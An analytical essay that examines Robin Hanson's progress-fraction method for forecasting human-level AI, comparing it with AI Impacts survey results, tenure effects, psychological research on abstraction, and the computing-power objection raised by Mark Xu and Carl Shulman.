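The progress fractions in the 2016 survey implied the same date as the direct question about HLMI, so fractions and date forecasts did not generally conflict. That date was 50 years earlier than the median for FAOL. Fractions implied a much later date than the HLMI forecast only in Hanson's sample, where the median was 372 years from 2020, and among the 2016 respondents who had been in their areas longest.

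The exact match is partly luck, because it depends on using the version of the HLMI question that produced earlier dates. Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave HLMI only a 30% chance by 2056, and the combined curve reaches 50% in 2061. If AI Impacts had compared the fractions with either of these results, the two methods would still look roughly compatible, but they would not match exactly.

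Strictly speaking, the two dates also shouldn't be equal, because most areas that consist of tasks should reach human level before HLMI arrives. If the median area doesn't reach human level until 2056, about half of the areas will still be below it in the year when the chance of HLMI reaches 50%. Some of those areas are techniques that human-level AI might never need, but many of the others would have to progress faster for HLMI to arrive by then.

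Most respondents thought their areas were already speeding up. AI Impacts found that 67% reported faster progress in the second half of their time in the area, and Grace and colleagues report that 10% said progress was faster in the first half. A table in the 2017 paper gives 65% and 11% instead. The median career in the sample was six years, so for a typical respondent the second half was the last three years.

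If the faster recent pace continued, the linear dates would be too late. Respondents said only which half was faster, not by how much, so their answers aren't enough to correct the 2056 date.

AI Impacts left out the four answers of 100% or more because it wanted to know how long the unfinished areas would take. A forecast of when the median area reaches human level should include the finished areas as having already reached it. Adding the four answers back would move the median only two places earlier in a list of more than a hundred, so leaving them out probably made little difference.

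The progress-fraction question had only one wording, so the survey can't show how much the fractions depend on it. AI Impacts could, for instance, have asked how many more periods of the same length the area would need at the same pace. A researcher who says 10% to the original question should say "nine" to this one. But the two versions of the date questions produced such different answers that many researchers might well have said three or four, which would have shortened their forecasts by more than half.

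### Broad and narrow areas

Some respondents named a whole discipline as their area, such as "machine learning" or "deep learning", and others named something narrower, such as "robotics". AI Impacts guessed that the broad answers might be a better guide to AI as a whole. The median was 32 years from 2020 (2052) for the broad answers and 44 years (2064) for the narrow ones.

The order is odd, because machine learning as a whole should reach human level only once its branches have. This may be because most people who called their area "deep learning" had entered it recently, and respondents with short tenures tended to have early implied dates. "Human level at machine learning" is also vague. A speech recognition researcher can compare a program with a human listener, but a machine learning researcher has to decide which human ability to use for comparison.

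The analysis reports 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, which makes 139, but it used only 107 answers. At least one of these counts must be wrong unless some answers went into both groups. The analysis also gives 69 as the number of respondents with less than ten years of tenure, so someone may have copied that figure into the wrong place. If the 70 is right, there were 37 broad answers. AI Impacts also puts the number of areas at 42, but the list it calls complete contains only 24 different names.

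These slips don't show that the medians are wrong, but they make the 12-year difference between the groups less trustworthy. The narrow areas, which best fit Hanson's question, still show a mild version of the conflict he found. Their median linear date, 2064, is eight years later than the direct median for HLMI.

### Longer tenure, later dates

Hanson himself proposed the most revealing test of the 2016 data. In his 2020 email to AI Impacts, he suggested limiting the 2016 sample to people with at least twenty years in their fields, or checking whether answers varied with tenure. They varied a great deal:

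| Tenure | Respondents | Median time to human level from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| All | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |

The eight people in the third row are also counted in the second. Their median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one or two different respondents could have changed it a lot. The contrast between the first two rows is based on many more people. Three of the four forecasts of more than 1,000 years in the whole sample came from the 38 respondents with ten years or more.

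Respondents with at least ten years of tenure had a median date of 2106, which is also the median date for FAOL, 90 years from 2016. The fractions can be made to agree exactly with the answers to either of the direct questions, depending on which respondents one picks.

AI Impacts offers two explanations. Most of the progress may have been recent, so slow early years lower the average rate over a long period. Or newer researchers may overrate the progress they have seen. A third possibility is that people name similar fractions whatever the length of the period.

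#### Recent acceleration

Suppose that over the last twenty years an area covered 15% of the distance from its starting point to human level, with 3% in the first fifteen years and 12% in the last five. A veteran who has been there for all twenty years reports 15%, which implies 113 more years. A newcomer who arrived five years ago measures from a later starting point and reports a little over 12%, which implies 35 more years. Both reports are correct, but the newcomer's covers only the faster period, so it gives the better forecast if the recent pace continues.

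This could well have happened in machine learning. Deep learning had transformed speech and image recognition in the few years before the survey, and two-thirds of respondents reported acceleration. AI Impacts found that a majority in every tenure group reported it.

But unless the area went backward at some point, acceleration can make the veteran's forecast at most four times as long as the newcomer's. The veteran's twenty years include the newcomer's five, so the area made at least as much progress in the longer period, and the veteran's average speed is at least a quarter of the newcomer's. The veteran's forecast is four times as long only if the area made no progress in the first fifteen of those twenty years. In the example above, a twelvefold increase in speed makes the veteran's forecast just over three times the newcomer's.

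The differences in the survey are about as large as this limit allows, or larger. Counted from 2016, the median forecast was 28 years for people with under ten years of tenure and 146 years for those with twenty or more, a ratio of 5.2. If the newer group typically had five years of tenure, a ratio that large would require the veterans to have had about 26 years, and their areas to have made all of their progress in the last five. Comparing the newer group with everyone who had at least ten years of tenure gives a ratio of 3.2, which would require about 16 years of tenure and, again, no progress before the last five years.

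This test is rough because the groups worked in different areas and a ratio of medians from eight people is unreliable. Veterans may also be concentrated in older, harder areas, which would give them later dates even if progress had not accelerated. Still, recent acceleration alone would explain the results only if machine learning had made almost no progress before about 2011, and few people who worked in the field then would accept that.

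#### Optimistic newcomers

If newer researchers are simply more hopeful about AI, they should also give earlier dates when asked directly. Grace and colleagues found no such pattern in the answers about HLMI. In their regression, which controlled for citations, gender, region and the version of the question, a one-standard-deviation increase in seniority went with a forecast about 10% longer, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). They measured seniority as years since starting a PhD, which isn't quite the same as tenure in one area, though the two usually rise together. The 2023 survey, which used time in the field, found no significant effect on HLMI dates either.

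That effect is tiny compared with a threefold or fivefold difference. The newcomers' extrapolated dates were much earlier than their seniors', but their direct forecasts were not, so general optimism about AI looks like a poor explanation.

Dates for HLMI can't reveal a more specific kind of optimism. A researcher might overrate the advances of the last five years, perhaps because they include his own work, and still give a cautious date for HLMI.

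#### Similar fractions for any period

Suppose everyone answers 20%, however long they have been in the area. Five years of tenure then implies 20 more years, ten years implies 40, and twenty years implies 80. The extrapolated dates differ widely only because respondents entered different numbers of years on the line before.

People might do this because the question is hard and "some progress, but a long way to go" feels like 10% or 20% whether the period is five years or twenty. They would be reporting an impression of the area, with little attention to when they joined it.

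The medians fit this idea well. AI Impacts doesn't give the typical tenure in each group, but 5, 13 and 22 years are reasonable guesses for the groups with under ten years, ten or more, and twenty or more. With those tenures, forecasts of 28, 90 and 146 years from 2016 correspond to progress fractions of roughly 15%, 13% and 13%. With other plausible tenures, all three fractions stay between 10% and 18%.

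If every area had been progressing at a constant speed and had 40 years to go, people who had worked in their area for 5, 13 and 22 years should have reported that about 11%, 25% and 35% of the distance had been covered. Instead, the most experienced group seems to have reported about the same share as the newcomers, despite having watched more than four times as many years of research.

Extreme acceleration would produce the same flat pattern, since a veteran whose area stood still until five years ago has no more progress to report than a newcomer. The fractions alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. But a habit of giving similar answers explains the pattern without assuming that progress stood still before 2011, and it also explains why seniority had so little effect on the direct dates. This habit probably accounts for the largest part of the tenure effect, with some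 real acceleration also contributing.

A better questionnaire could settle the matter by asking each veteran for two fractions, one for their whole tenure and one for the last five years. If progress had been steady over twenty years, about a quarter of it should fall in the last five. If most of the progress was recent, the two answers should be nearly equal, and the veteran could explain what had changed. Asking some veterans only about twenty years and others only about five would show whether people adjust their answers to the period without a prompt to compare.

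If the habit is real, it undermines the early dates as much as the late ones. For someone who always answers 14%, the forecast time left until human-level AI is about six times their tenure. If they give the same answer a year later, the forecast date becomes about seven years later, even if nothing has happened in the field.

The overall median of 2056 would then depend on how many newcomers were in the sample. Nearly two-thirds of the people whose answers AI Impacts used had been in their areas for less than ten years. The researchers who did not respond had longer careers on average. If they had responded, the extrapolated median would probably have been later, while the direct dates would hardly have changed. Some mix of newcomers and veterans would make the two methods agree, and the 2016 sample was close to that mix.

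Hanson avoided part of this problem by asking everyone about a twenty-year period, so differences in tenure can't make the dates implied by their answers vary. But if his respondents would have given similar fractions for a shorter period, much of the difference between his forecast and the usual ones comes from his choice of twenty years.

### What tenure doesn't explain

Limiting the 2016 sample to people with at least twenty years in their areas raises the median from 36 years to 142, still far short of Hanson's 372. The remaining difference in the answers themselves is modest. For someone with exactly twenty years of tenure, a forecast of 142 years from 2020 corresponds to a progress fraction of about 12%, compared with Hanson's median answer of 5%.

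Several differences between the surveys could explain the gap of seven percentage points. Hanson's respondents came from a wider range of AI, including areas that had gained little from machine learning. Most of them answered before 2016, when there was less recent progress to report. He told at least the later ones to judge their fields as people had conceived them twenty years earlier, and some may have known that his own guess was 5–10%. Chance could also have produced much of the gap, since one survey had eight people and the other had fifteen answers.

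## Why Hanson trusted the fractions over the dates

Hanson defended his method at length in September 2019, when Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts interviewed him. He still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Bergal (2019) remarked afterwards that this was much longer than the fifty years AI researchers gave.

Hanson agreed that researchers say 40 or 50 years when asked for a date, but he considered these dates unreliable because they change when the question changes. He argued that people who think about AI as a whole think abstractly and overlook obstacles, whereas a researcher who looks back on twenty years of work in her own area remembers the problems she failed to solve. Her estimate of past progress is therefore a better basis for a forecast, as long as research continues under similar conditions. He also argued that innovation comes mostly in small steps, which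 makes it unlikely that human-level AI will arrive surprisingly early.

### Dates that change with the question

Hanson's evidence against the dates was the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Speaking from memory, he said the FAOL question was about when most people would lose their jobs, and that the forecast times were about twice as long. The 2016 survey supports his case more strongly than he recalled, because its question was about when machines could do every occupation, not when employers would use them, and because the gap was wider than he remembered.

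The gap discredits the dates, but it doesn't make the fractions more credible. Hanson's test was to ask for the same thing in different ways and compare the answers. Nobody had applied that test to the progress fraction, which had only one wording in the 2016 survey. The fractions do badly on the closest available check, a comparison of respondents by tenure, since newcomers' answers implied far earlier dates than veterans' did.

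The gap also does not show which date is wrong. Hanson assumed that people gave the earlier one carelessly. But people who consider one occupation at a time may set their dates too late, because it is hard to imagine a machine doing a job before anyone has shown how.

### Near and far

Hanson used construal-level theory to explain why the early date would be the careless one. According to this psychological theory, people think more abstractly about things that feel distant, whether because they are far off in time or space, are unlikely, or concern someone else. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about love and well-dressed people, but the day before, the guest works out what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

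Hanson called the two ways of thinking "far" and "near". He said that in far mode people trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details. For example, people confidently expect a happy marriage but are unsure whether their current relationship will survive next week, even though a happy marriage consists of such weeks. He considered the date of AI's arrival a far question and the progress in a researcher's own area a near one.

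The evidence for the theory has weakened. Soderberg, Callahan and Kochersberger (2015), in *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, pooled the published experiments and found a medium-sized effect. Calderon and colleagues then ran four experiments in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants, and found almost no effect.

One of the four repeated a well-known 1998 study of distance in time. Participants imagined doing activities either tomorrow or next year, and chose whether to describe each by its purpose or its steps. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* gives an example from the original study, in which moving into a new apartment could be "starting a new life" or packing boxes. The difference between the groups was 0.92 standard deviations in 1998 and 0.08 in the replication. In the replication, people who imagined next year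 chose the description of purpose for an average of 0.32 more of the 19 activities than people who imagined tomorrow.

Distance in space and likelihood had no clear effect. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the team allowed for the abstract descriptions sounding more positive. The questionnaire was probably sensitive enough, because its scores had changed strongly in an earlier test that told people directly to think abstractly or concretely. Small samples are a more likely reason for the earlier successes. The median experiment in the older literature had 70 participants, while reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 takes almost 5,000.

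A second project picked 20 published studies of the theory at random and repeated them with larger samples. According to *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference on improving psychological research, 19 of the 20 failed to replicate.

AI researchers may still think more concretely about one question than the other. The participants in the 78 laboratories had an average age of about 22, and nobody asked them to forecast a technology. But Hanson relied on the theory to explain why one kind of answer deserves more trust, and its central claim has mostly failed in large-scale tests.

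The theory fits Hanson's argument awkwardly. A progress fraction asks about the state of a field twenty years ago, and the theory implies that people think about the distant past as vaguely as the distant future. That may be wrong, since Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, found that people readily associated abstract words with the future but saw little sign of such a link with the past. Even so, the researcher also has to picture human-level ability in her area, which nobody has seen in a machine, so part of the question Hanson treated as near is about something distant.

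His point about neglected obstacles could be right even if the theory is wrong. In the 2016 survey, people who had first considered particular occupations gave much later dates than people who considered all tasks at once. But the fractions in the same survey are evidence against his point. If thinking about one's own area brings forgotten obstacles to mind, the fractions should have implied later dates than the HLMI question, but over all respondents both resulted in 2056.

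### What a veteran knows

Hanson would reply that most of those respondents hadn't been in their areas long enough. He recalled that in the 1960s people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. Long experience corrects this mistake, because veterans have seen how many kinds of problem there are. They can list the assumptions that made the task easier for AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. For instance, the rules of Go never change, and both players can see the whole board.

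That is a good reason to ask veterans whether human-level AI is near. To estimate a fraction, though, a researcher must also judge how much work the remaining obstacles will take. Software managers have long, discouraging experience with that kind of judgment. Programmers often report that a project is 90% finished and are still reporting it many weeks later. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, studied the problem with a computer simulation of a NASA project. He traced it to two causes that reinforce each other: people underestimate the whole job, and they can't see clearly how much of it they have done.

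Suppose a team expects a program to need 100 pieces of work and finishes 90 of them in 90 weeks. It reports that the program is 90% done and expects to finish in ten more weeks. If the program actually needs 150 pieces, the team is 60% done and has 60 weeks to go. As the team discovers the missing pieces, it adds them to the total about as fast as it finishes the old ones, so the percentage it reports hardly changes.

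Having to redo work has the same effect. Modern Analyst's *Hey, Phil, how are you coming on that subsystem?*, an article for practitioners, cites studies in which rework takes 30% to 50% of total effort on a typical software project, though plans often leave it out. Similarly, when researchers give up on an approach, some of the progress they thought they had made turns out not to have brought them closer to their goal.

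If AI researchers overestimate their progress as programmers do, human-level AI is even further away than Hanson calculated. That would strengthen his conclusion but weaken the case for his method, which trusts people close to the work to say how much of it is done. The comparison is loose, though, because a programmer who reports being 90% done has a specification and has probably built something similar before, while a researcher who reports 5% has neither advantage.

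Modern Analyst's remedy is to split the work into small parts, count only those completely finished, and calculate the percentage from that count. Hanson suggested to AI Impacts a similar method, which was to list the difficult aspects of each problem and show which ones researchers could handle so far. Such a list would be easier to check than a single fraction, but someone would still have to judge how hard the unsolved items were.

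Research on planning supports the same conclusion as the software studies. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people are too optimistic because they treat their problem as unique, base their forecasts on plans and scenarios, and neglect the statistics of the past. Hanson's method avoids part of this error because it extrapolates from past progress and needs no plan. But a single unfinished subfield offers no group of comparable cases, and Kahneman wrote in his McKinsey Quarterly article that an outside view gives a rough idea of the answer if the forecaster has chosen the right group.

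In the interview, Hanson did propose a proper outside view of a different question: how often insiders who see radical potential in their field, and ask others to fund it, turn out to be right. He gave no figures. Such a count would be useful on both sides, since one could also count how often veterans who thought a goal was far off were right.

Long experience can also mislead. A veteran knows the obstacles that stopped the methods she has tried, but a method from another subfield may get around many of them. She could even try the new method and dismiss it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, over an older design grew with the computing used in training. They warn that such an innovation can look modest in a small experiment. Researchers introduced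 the transformer in 2017, the year of the last answer in Hanson's poll.

None of these studies tested AI researchers' progress fractions. The psychologists worked mostly with students, and the software research is about projects with a known goal. Hanson didn't cite a direct test. Such a test would need fractions that researchers gave before their subfield reached human level, and the date it did.

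### The condition that research stays similar

Hanson's condition that past rates hold only while research stays broadly similar is sensible, but he and his critics disagree about whether it will be met. Someone who expects human-level AI in thirty years can accept every fraction in his poll and still argue that the field no longer works the way it did. A veteran's twenty years of experience can't resolve this disagreement, because it shows how fast research moved under the old conditions.

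Hanson thought little had changed mainly because people had been excited about AI before. He counted booms in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1990s. Each time, he said, people pointed to impressive demonstrations, much as they were pointing to AlphaGo in 2019.

Three failed booms are weak evidence about a fourth. Every boom before the first success has to fail, so people would see a run of failures whether or not the fourth would succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. That makes one success in five tries, or a 20% chance that the fourth boom succeeds. This estimate is very rough, but far too high to support a confident forecast that human-level AI is centuries away.

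Hanson also had data on how automated jobs were. Over about twenty years, raters had scored some 800 kinds of American job on a five-point scale. He found that about 25 ordinary characteristics of a job predicted half of the variation in these scores, and that this pattern had hardly changed. He would have expected it to shift if AI were already transforming work. But he also pointed out that most automation has nothing to do with AI research. Laboratories could have been making rapid progress for years before it affected these scores.

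Meanwhile, the tools seemed to have changed. Hanson said in the interview that researchers used to do a lot of work to build a system, whereas in machine learning they hope to run a general algorithm that finds the right system for them. He doubted that the available algorithms were close to good enough. He may have been right, but a field that has changed its basic way of working doesn't obviously meet his condition. Some later respondents in his own poll had also reported faster progress.

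### Many small steps

Even if the average forecast puts human-level AI centuries away, it might arrive early by luck. Hanson thought this very unlikely, because he expected human-level AI to require a great many small discoveries.

Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If everything depends on one discovery that could come at any time, its chance of coming is 1 in 200 each year, or almost 10% over the next twenty years. Hanson agreed that this would be a reason to start preparing early. Now suppose it takes 100 discoveries, one after another, each with an average wait of two years. Some will come early and others late, so most of the variation cancels out. The average total is still 200 years, but the standard deviation is only 20 years. (For *n* independent steps of this kind, the standard deviation is the average total divided by √*n*.) That is close to Hanson's description, in which the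 work takes "10% less or 10% more" time than expected.

Hanson drew his evidence for progress in small steps from outside AI. He recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. He also argued that most useful tools are specialized, and saw no reason to expect the tools behind intelligence to be different. He admitted that AlphaGo was a jump, but said it was not unusual by the standards of the previous seventy years of computing.

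He relied especially on citations, which he took as a measure of how much each research paper had contributed. In his account, the few papers that are cited very often receive a fairly small share of all citations, and this pattern is the same in every field. In *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano had divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, and concluded that the distributions then matched across disciplines.

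Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked this in 184 fields. If the claim were exactly true, about 10% of the articles in each field would be among the most cited tenth overall, after the same adjustment. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the study of paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, while chance alone would produce about 13. Hanson was roughly right, since many fields look alike, but the pattern isn't universal.

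Citations are a doubtful measure of the size of a discovery, because they count how often other researchers mention a paper. If every field had the same distribution of citations no matter what it discovered, nobody could use citations to identify a field that advanced in unusually large steps. Hanson partly acknowledged this when he said that fields might differ "in some more fundamental sense".

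The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) partly supports Hanson on the narrower question of sudden breakthroughs. It concludes that large, sudden improvements across many AI abilities are rare but possible, and that the evidence is very limited.

Hanson told his interviewers that he would change his mind if researchers built systems with different architectures, or overall designs, and found that the design greatly affected performance. A better architecture that improved performance by 10% would make little difference to when human-level AI arrived, but one that made a system 10 or 100 times better could let one team suddenly pull far ahead.

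Gundlach and colleagues later did something close to this. They trained small language models using the transformer and an older design, the LSTM, and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. They estimated the transformer's advantage at about 77 times at the scale of 2017 models, well inside the range Hanson said would matter.

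They also estimated where the efficiency gains in training language models up to 2023 came from, and could account for a total improvement of about 3,360 times. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed 3.7. The other improvements they counted contributed a combined factor of only 2.6. Because the factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two big changes make up 88% of the total. An earlier study had estimated the whole gain at 22,000 times. Even if small improvements explain all of the difference, the two big changes still account for about 70%.

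The factor of 352 is extrapolated from tiny models, the largest with 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Training efficiency is also only one part of progress in AI. Hanson could add that the transformer combined earlier ideas, and he did say that big insights usually need many small ones to make them work. But language models are an important case, and most of their measured gain came from two changes, which is hard to reconcile with his view that progress comes in many small steps.

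Hanson's view about suddenness was better supported. The transformer's advantage grew as developers trained larger models, so much of the benefit arrived over several years.

But gradual progress can also be fast. If each of the 100 discoveries took an average of six months instead of two years, the total would fall from 200 years to 50, with a standard deviation of only 5 years, and no single step would be any larger. Small steps make it unlikely that luck will bring human-level AI early, but something that speeds up all of the steps together still could. Near the end of the interview, Bergal raised the most obvious candidate, the growth of computing power.

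## The objection from growing computing power

In July 2021 Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, published an objection to Hanson's forecast after interviewing Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI forecasting. Computing became hundreds of times cheaper during the twenty years that Hanson's respondents described. Linear extrapolation assumes that the future will resemble those years, so computing should keep getting cheaper at the same pace. Xu and Shulman calculated how much of it researchers would have after another 372 years, the median wait implied by Hanson's poll, and rejected the forecast because the amount was so large.

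Xu sent Hanson a draft and received no response, so Hanson's side of the argument has to come from his other writing.

### Ten percent of ten billion dollars

Xu begins with the example of a dollar that grows by 10% a year. It becomes $10 billion after about 241 years. It reaches $1 billion, or 10% of the goal, after about 217 years, and the other $9 billion takes only 24 more. An investor who extrapolated linearly from the first billion would expect to wait almost 2,000 more years.

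Measuring progress in tenfold increases corrects the forecast. Growing $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, at about 24 years each. By this measure, the investor is 10% of the way there in year 24, with only $10, and multiplying 24 years by ten gives the correct total of about 240 years. A scale like this, on which equal steps stand for equal multiplications, is called logarithmic.

A forecaster of AI has to guess both what drives progress and how fast that driver will grow, whereas the investor knows to measure money and knows it will keep growing at 10%. Xu and Shulman proposed computing power as the driver.

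### What 372 more years would buy

They started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also puts it, training GPT-3 took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Xu and Shulman then extended two past trends for 372 years:

| Quantity | Past trend | After 372 years |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on the largest training run | Grows with the world economy, at 3.5% a year | 10⁵ times as much |
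| Computing per dollar | Grows tenfold every 7.7 years | 10⁴⁸ times as much |
| Computing in the largest training run | Both trends together | 10⁵³ times as much, or 10⁷⁶ operations |

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind reached a similar result with a shortcut. If computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, it grows by a factor of 1000^(372/20), or about 10⁵⁶, in 372 years. Both calculations leave out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, so they are conservative in that respect. For several years before Xu wrote, the computing power used for the largest models had grown about tenfold a year.

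Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report on forecasting AI from computing power, estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She used this as an upper bound on what human-level AI might need, since natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives somewhat lower upper bounds based on the energy available to animals, 2 × 10⁴⁰ by one method and 6 × 10⁴⁰ by another.

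10⁷⁶ operations is 10³⁵ times the computation that Cotra estimates evolution performed, enough to repeat evolution billions of times for every star in the observable universe. It is also more than the Earth's energy supply could have powered. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would supply enough energy for roughly 10⁵⁵ erasures at room temperature.

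Xu and Shulman knew that their trends ran past physical limits. Their argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which accepts an assumption to show that it has an absurd consequence. If human-level AI needed 372 more years of progress like that of the past, it would require vastly more computing than the evolution of humans did.

The argument is much weaker against the 142 years implied by veterans' answers in the 2016 survey. Over that period, the same trends lead to 10⁴³ operations, only about a hundred times Cotra's figure for evolution. Xu called that requirement "more arguable but still extremely high", partly because human designers should be more efficient than natural selection.

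Evolution may also have used more computing than Cotra counted. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, pointed out that she included the animals' neurons but not the computing needed to simulate their environment. He thought the error could be many factors of ten. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* likewise argues that the bound may be far too low. A hundredfold correction would make the 142-year figure unremarkable, but the 372-year figure would need a correction of 10³⁵ to be tenable.

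Another worry is that evolution produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Intelligent observers always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however many other planets it failed on, so we can infer little about the odds from its success on Earth. Xu and Shulman doubted that intelligence is much harder to evolve than it appears, partly because similar abilities have evolved in separate lineages.

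Even if Cotra's bound is right, it doesn't support a forecast of a few decades. On the two trends in the table, the largest training run would reach 10⁴¹ operations in 2144, about 124 years after GPT-3. The argument counts heavily against Hanson's "two to four centuries" but hardly at all against his more cautious "at least a century". An earlier date requires faster growth in spending, or methods much more efficient than evolution. Xu and Shulman expected more efficient methods, but the reductio doesn't depend on that.

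### A field that improves by 7% a year

Linear extrapolation can fail badly when progress is exponential. Suppose a single number measures the ability of software in some field and grows continuously at 7% a year. The number is now 1 and human level is 16.4, so the field will reach human level in 40 years.

Twenty years ago the number was 0.25. A researcher who has worked in the subfield since then has seen it rise by 0.75 out of a total distance of 16.2, and correctly reports a progress fraction of 4.7%. Linear extrapolation from this gives 410 more years.

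A shorter memory helps only a little:

| Period described | Progress fraction | Linear forecast | Fraction on a logarithmic scale | Forecast from that fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4.7% | 410 years | 33% | 40 years |
| 5 years | 1.9% | About 260 years | 11% | 40 years |

The linear forecast is *T*(e^(*gH*) − 1) ÷ (1 − e^(−*gT*)), where *g* is the growth rate, *T* is the length of the period in years and *H* is the true wait in years. As *T* shrinks toward zero, the forecast in this example falls toward a minimum of 221 years. Even a perfect measurement of today's pace gives a date far too late, because most of the increase in pace is still to come.

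The forecast wait also falls much faster than time passes. If someone repeated the poll twenty years later, when the true wait was down to twenty years, the researchers' fractions would imply a wait of 81 years. Ten years after that, they would imply 27. With steady progress, the implied wait would fall by one year per year, so repeating the poll is a good way to tell the two cases apart.

A single fraction can't do that. The typical answer in Hanson's poll, 5% in twenty years, is compatible with very different futures depending on how fast ability is growing:

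| Yearly growth in ability | Progress in the second decade compared with the first | Years left after an answer of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None (steady progress) | The same | 380 |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 149 |
| 2% | 1.2 times | 99 |
| 3.5% | 1.4 times | 67 |
| 7% | 2 times | 39 |

The middle column matters because Hanson asked about acceleration. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning and had noticed no acceleration. At 7% growth, the second decade would have brought twice as much progress as the first, which an expert would probably notice. At 2%, it would have brought about a fifth more, which she could easily have missed, yet the wait would still fall from 380 years to 99. Her answer is therefore consistent with a wait of anywhere from about one century to nearly four, but it is hard to reconcile with 40 years unless the field later sped up.

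A post at Econlib (2011) had already made a similar point against Hanson, who argued that automation had advanced slowly and steadily for decades. An S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, can look like a straight line for a long time near the bottom. Its lower part also doesn't show whether it will level off below human level.

Exponential growth explains only part of the difference between veterans and newcomers in 2016. With growth of 7% a year, an estimate from someone with 22 years in a field would imply a wait about 1.7 times as long as an estimate from someone with five, but the actual medians differed by a factor of about five.

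### Would more computing be enough?

Shah thought Xu and Shulman had clearly refuted the 372-year figure, but he said one could reply that computing might not be the bottleneck, in which case researchers with unlimited computers still wouldn't know how to build human-level AI. He mostly believed that they could build it. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* states the two assumptions that Hanson would have to attack, which are that computing is the main obstacle and that laboratories won't be much worse than nature at turning it into intelligence.

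Hanson argued against the first in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He said that researchers already had hardware as powerful as an insect's brain but still couldn't match everything an insect does. An insect copes with many small, messy problems in a complicated environment, and no program did that reliably.

This is good evidence that hardware alone doesn't produce ability, but it compares the wrong quantities, because running an insect's brain takes far less computing than finding its design did. The design evolved over the lives of enormous numbers of insects, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations include that search. A laboratory with enough computing to run one insect's brain may have far too little to discover how to build one.

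Other evidence comes from problems where people have measured the contributions of hardware and software separately. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* estimates, with low confidence, that better algorithms have contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, which would put hardware's share of the total between half and two-thirds. Individual cases vary. In the Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson quotes a report on a production-planning problem that computers learned to solve 43 million times faster in fifteen years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Hardware's share was therefore about 39% on a logarithmic scale.

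The division may be misleading, though, if better hardware also leads to better algorithms, as Hanson himself suggested. Researchers may always have plenty of ideas that their computers are too slow to test, so each new generation of machines lets them find a few that work. They may also know good methods that work well only on bigger machines. He inferred that progress in algorithms would slow when progress in hardware did.

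Some algorithmic advances become more useful as computing power grows. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multi-query attention, a way of saving memory in language models. It did little for the small models on which researchers first tried it in 2019, but became important as models grew. The transformer's advantage over the older design also grew with the computing power available. Layer normalization, in contrast, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, helped at every size.

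The blogger at Bayesian Investor gave Hanson's idea less than a 50% chance of being right, because the evidence fits equally well with a third cause of both kinds of progress. But if Hanson is right, he can hardly reply to Xu and Shulman that computing isn't the bottleneck, because on his own account much of the progress his respondents reported depended on computing.

### What researchers said about hardware

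The surveys of machine-learning researchers asked about this directly. In 2016 AI Impacts told respondents that the cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and asked how much less progress AI would have made if it had fallen by a factor of only 5. Other questions imagined cuts in other inputs. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports the answers when a new sample considered the same changes. The median reductions were:

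| Imagined change over the past decade | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% less progress | 60% less progress |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

Researchers evidently thought hardware mattered a lot. Hardware tied with algorithms for the largest effect in 2016, when 64 people answered the question about it, and ranked first in 2022.

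The answers can't be separate shares of progress, because the 2016 medians add up to 210%. Some of the inputs overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and computers. Others may depend on each other. If new algorithms require better hardware, and better hardware is wasted without new algorithms, halving either one could halve progress.

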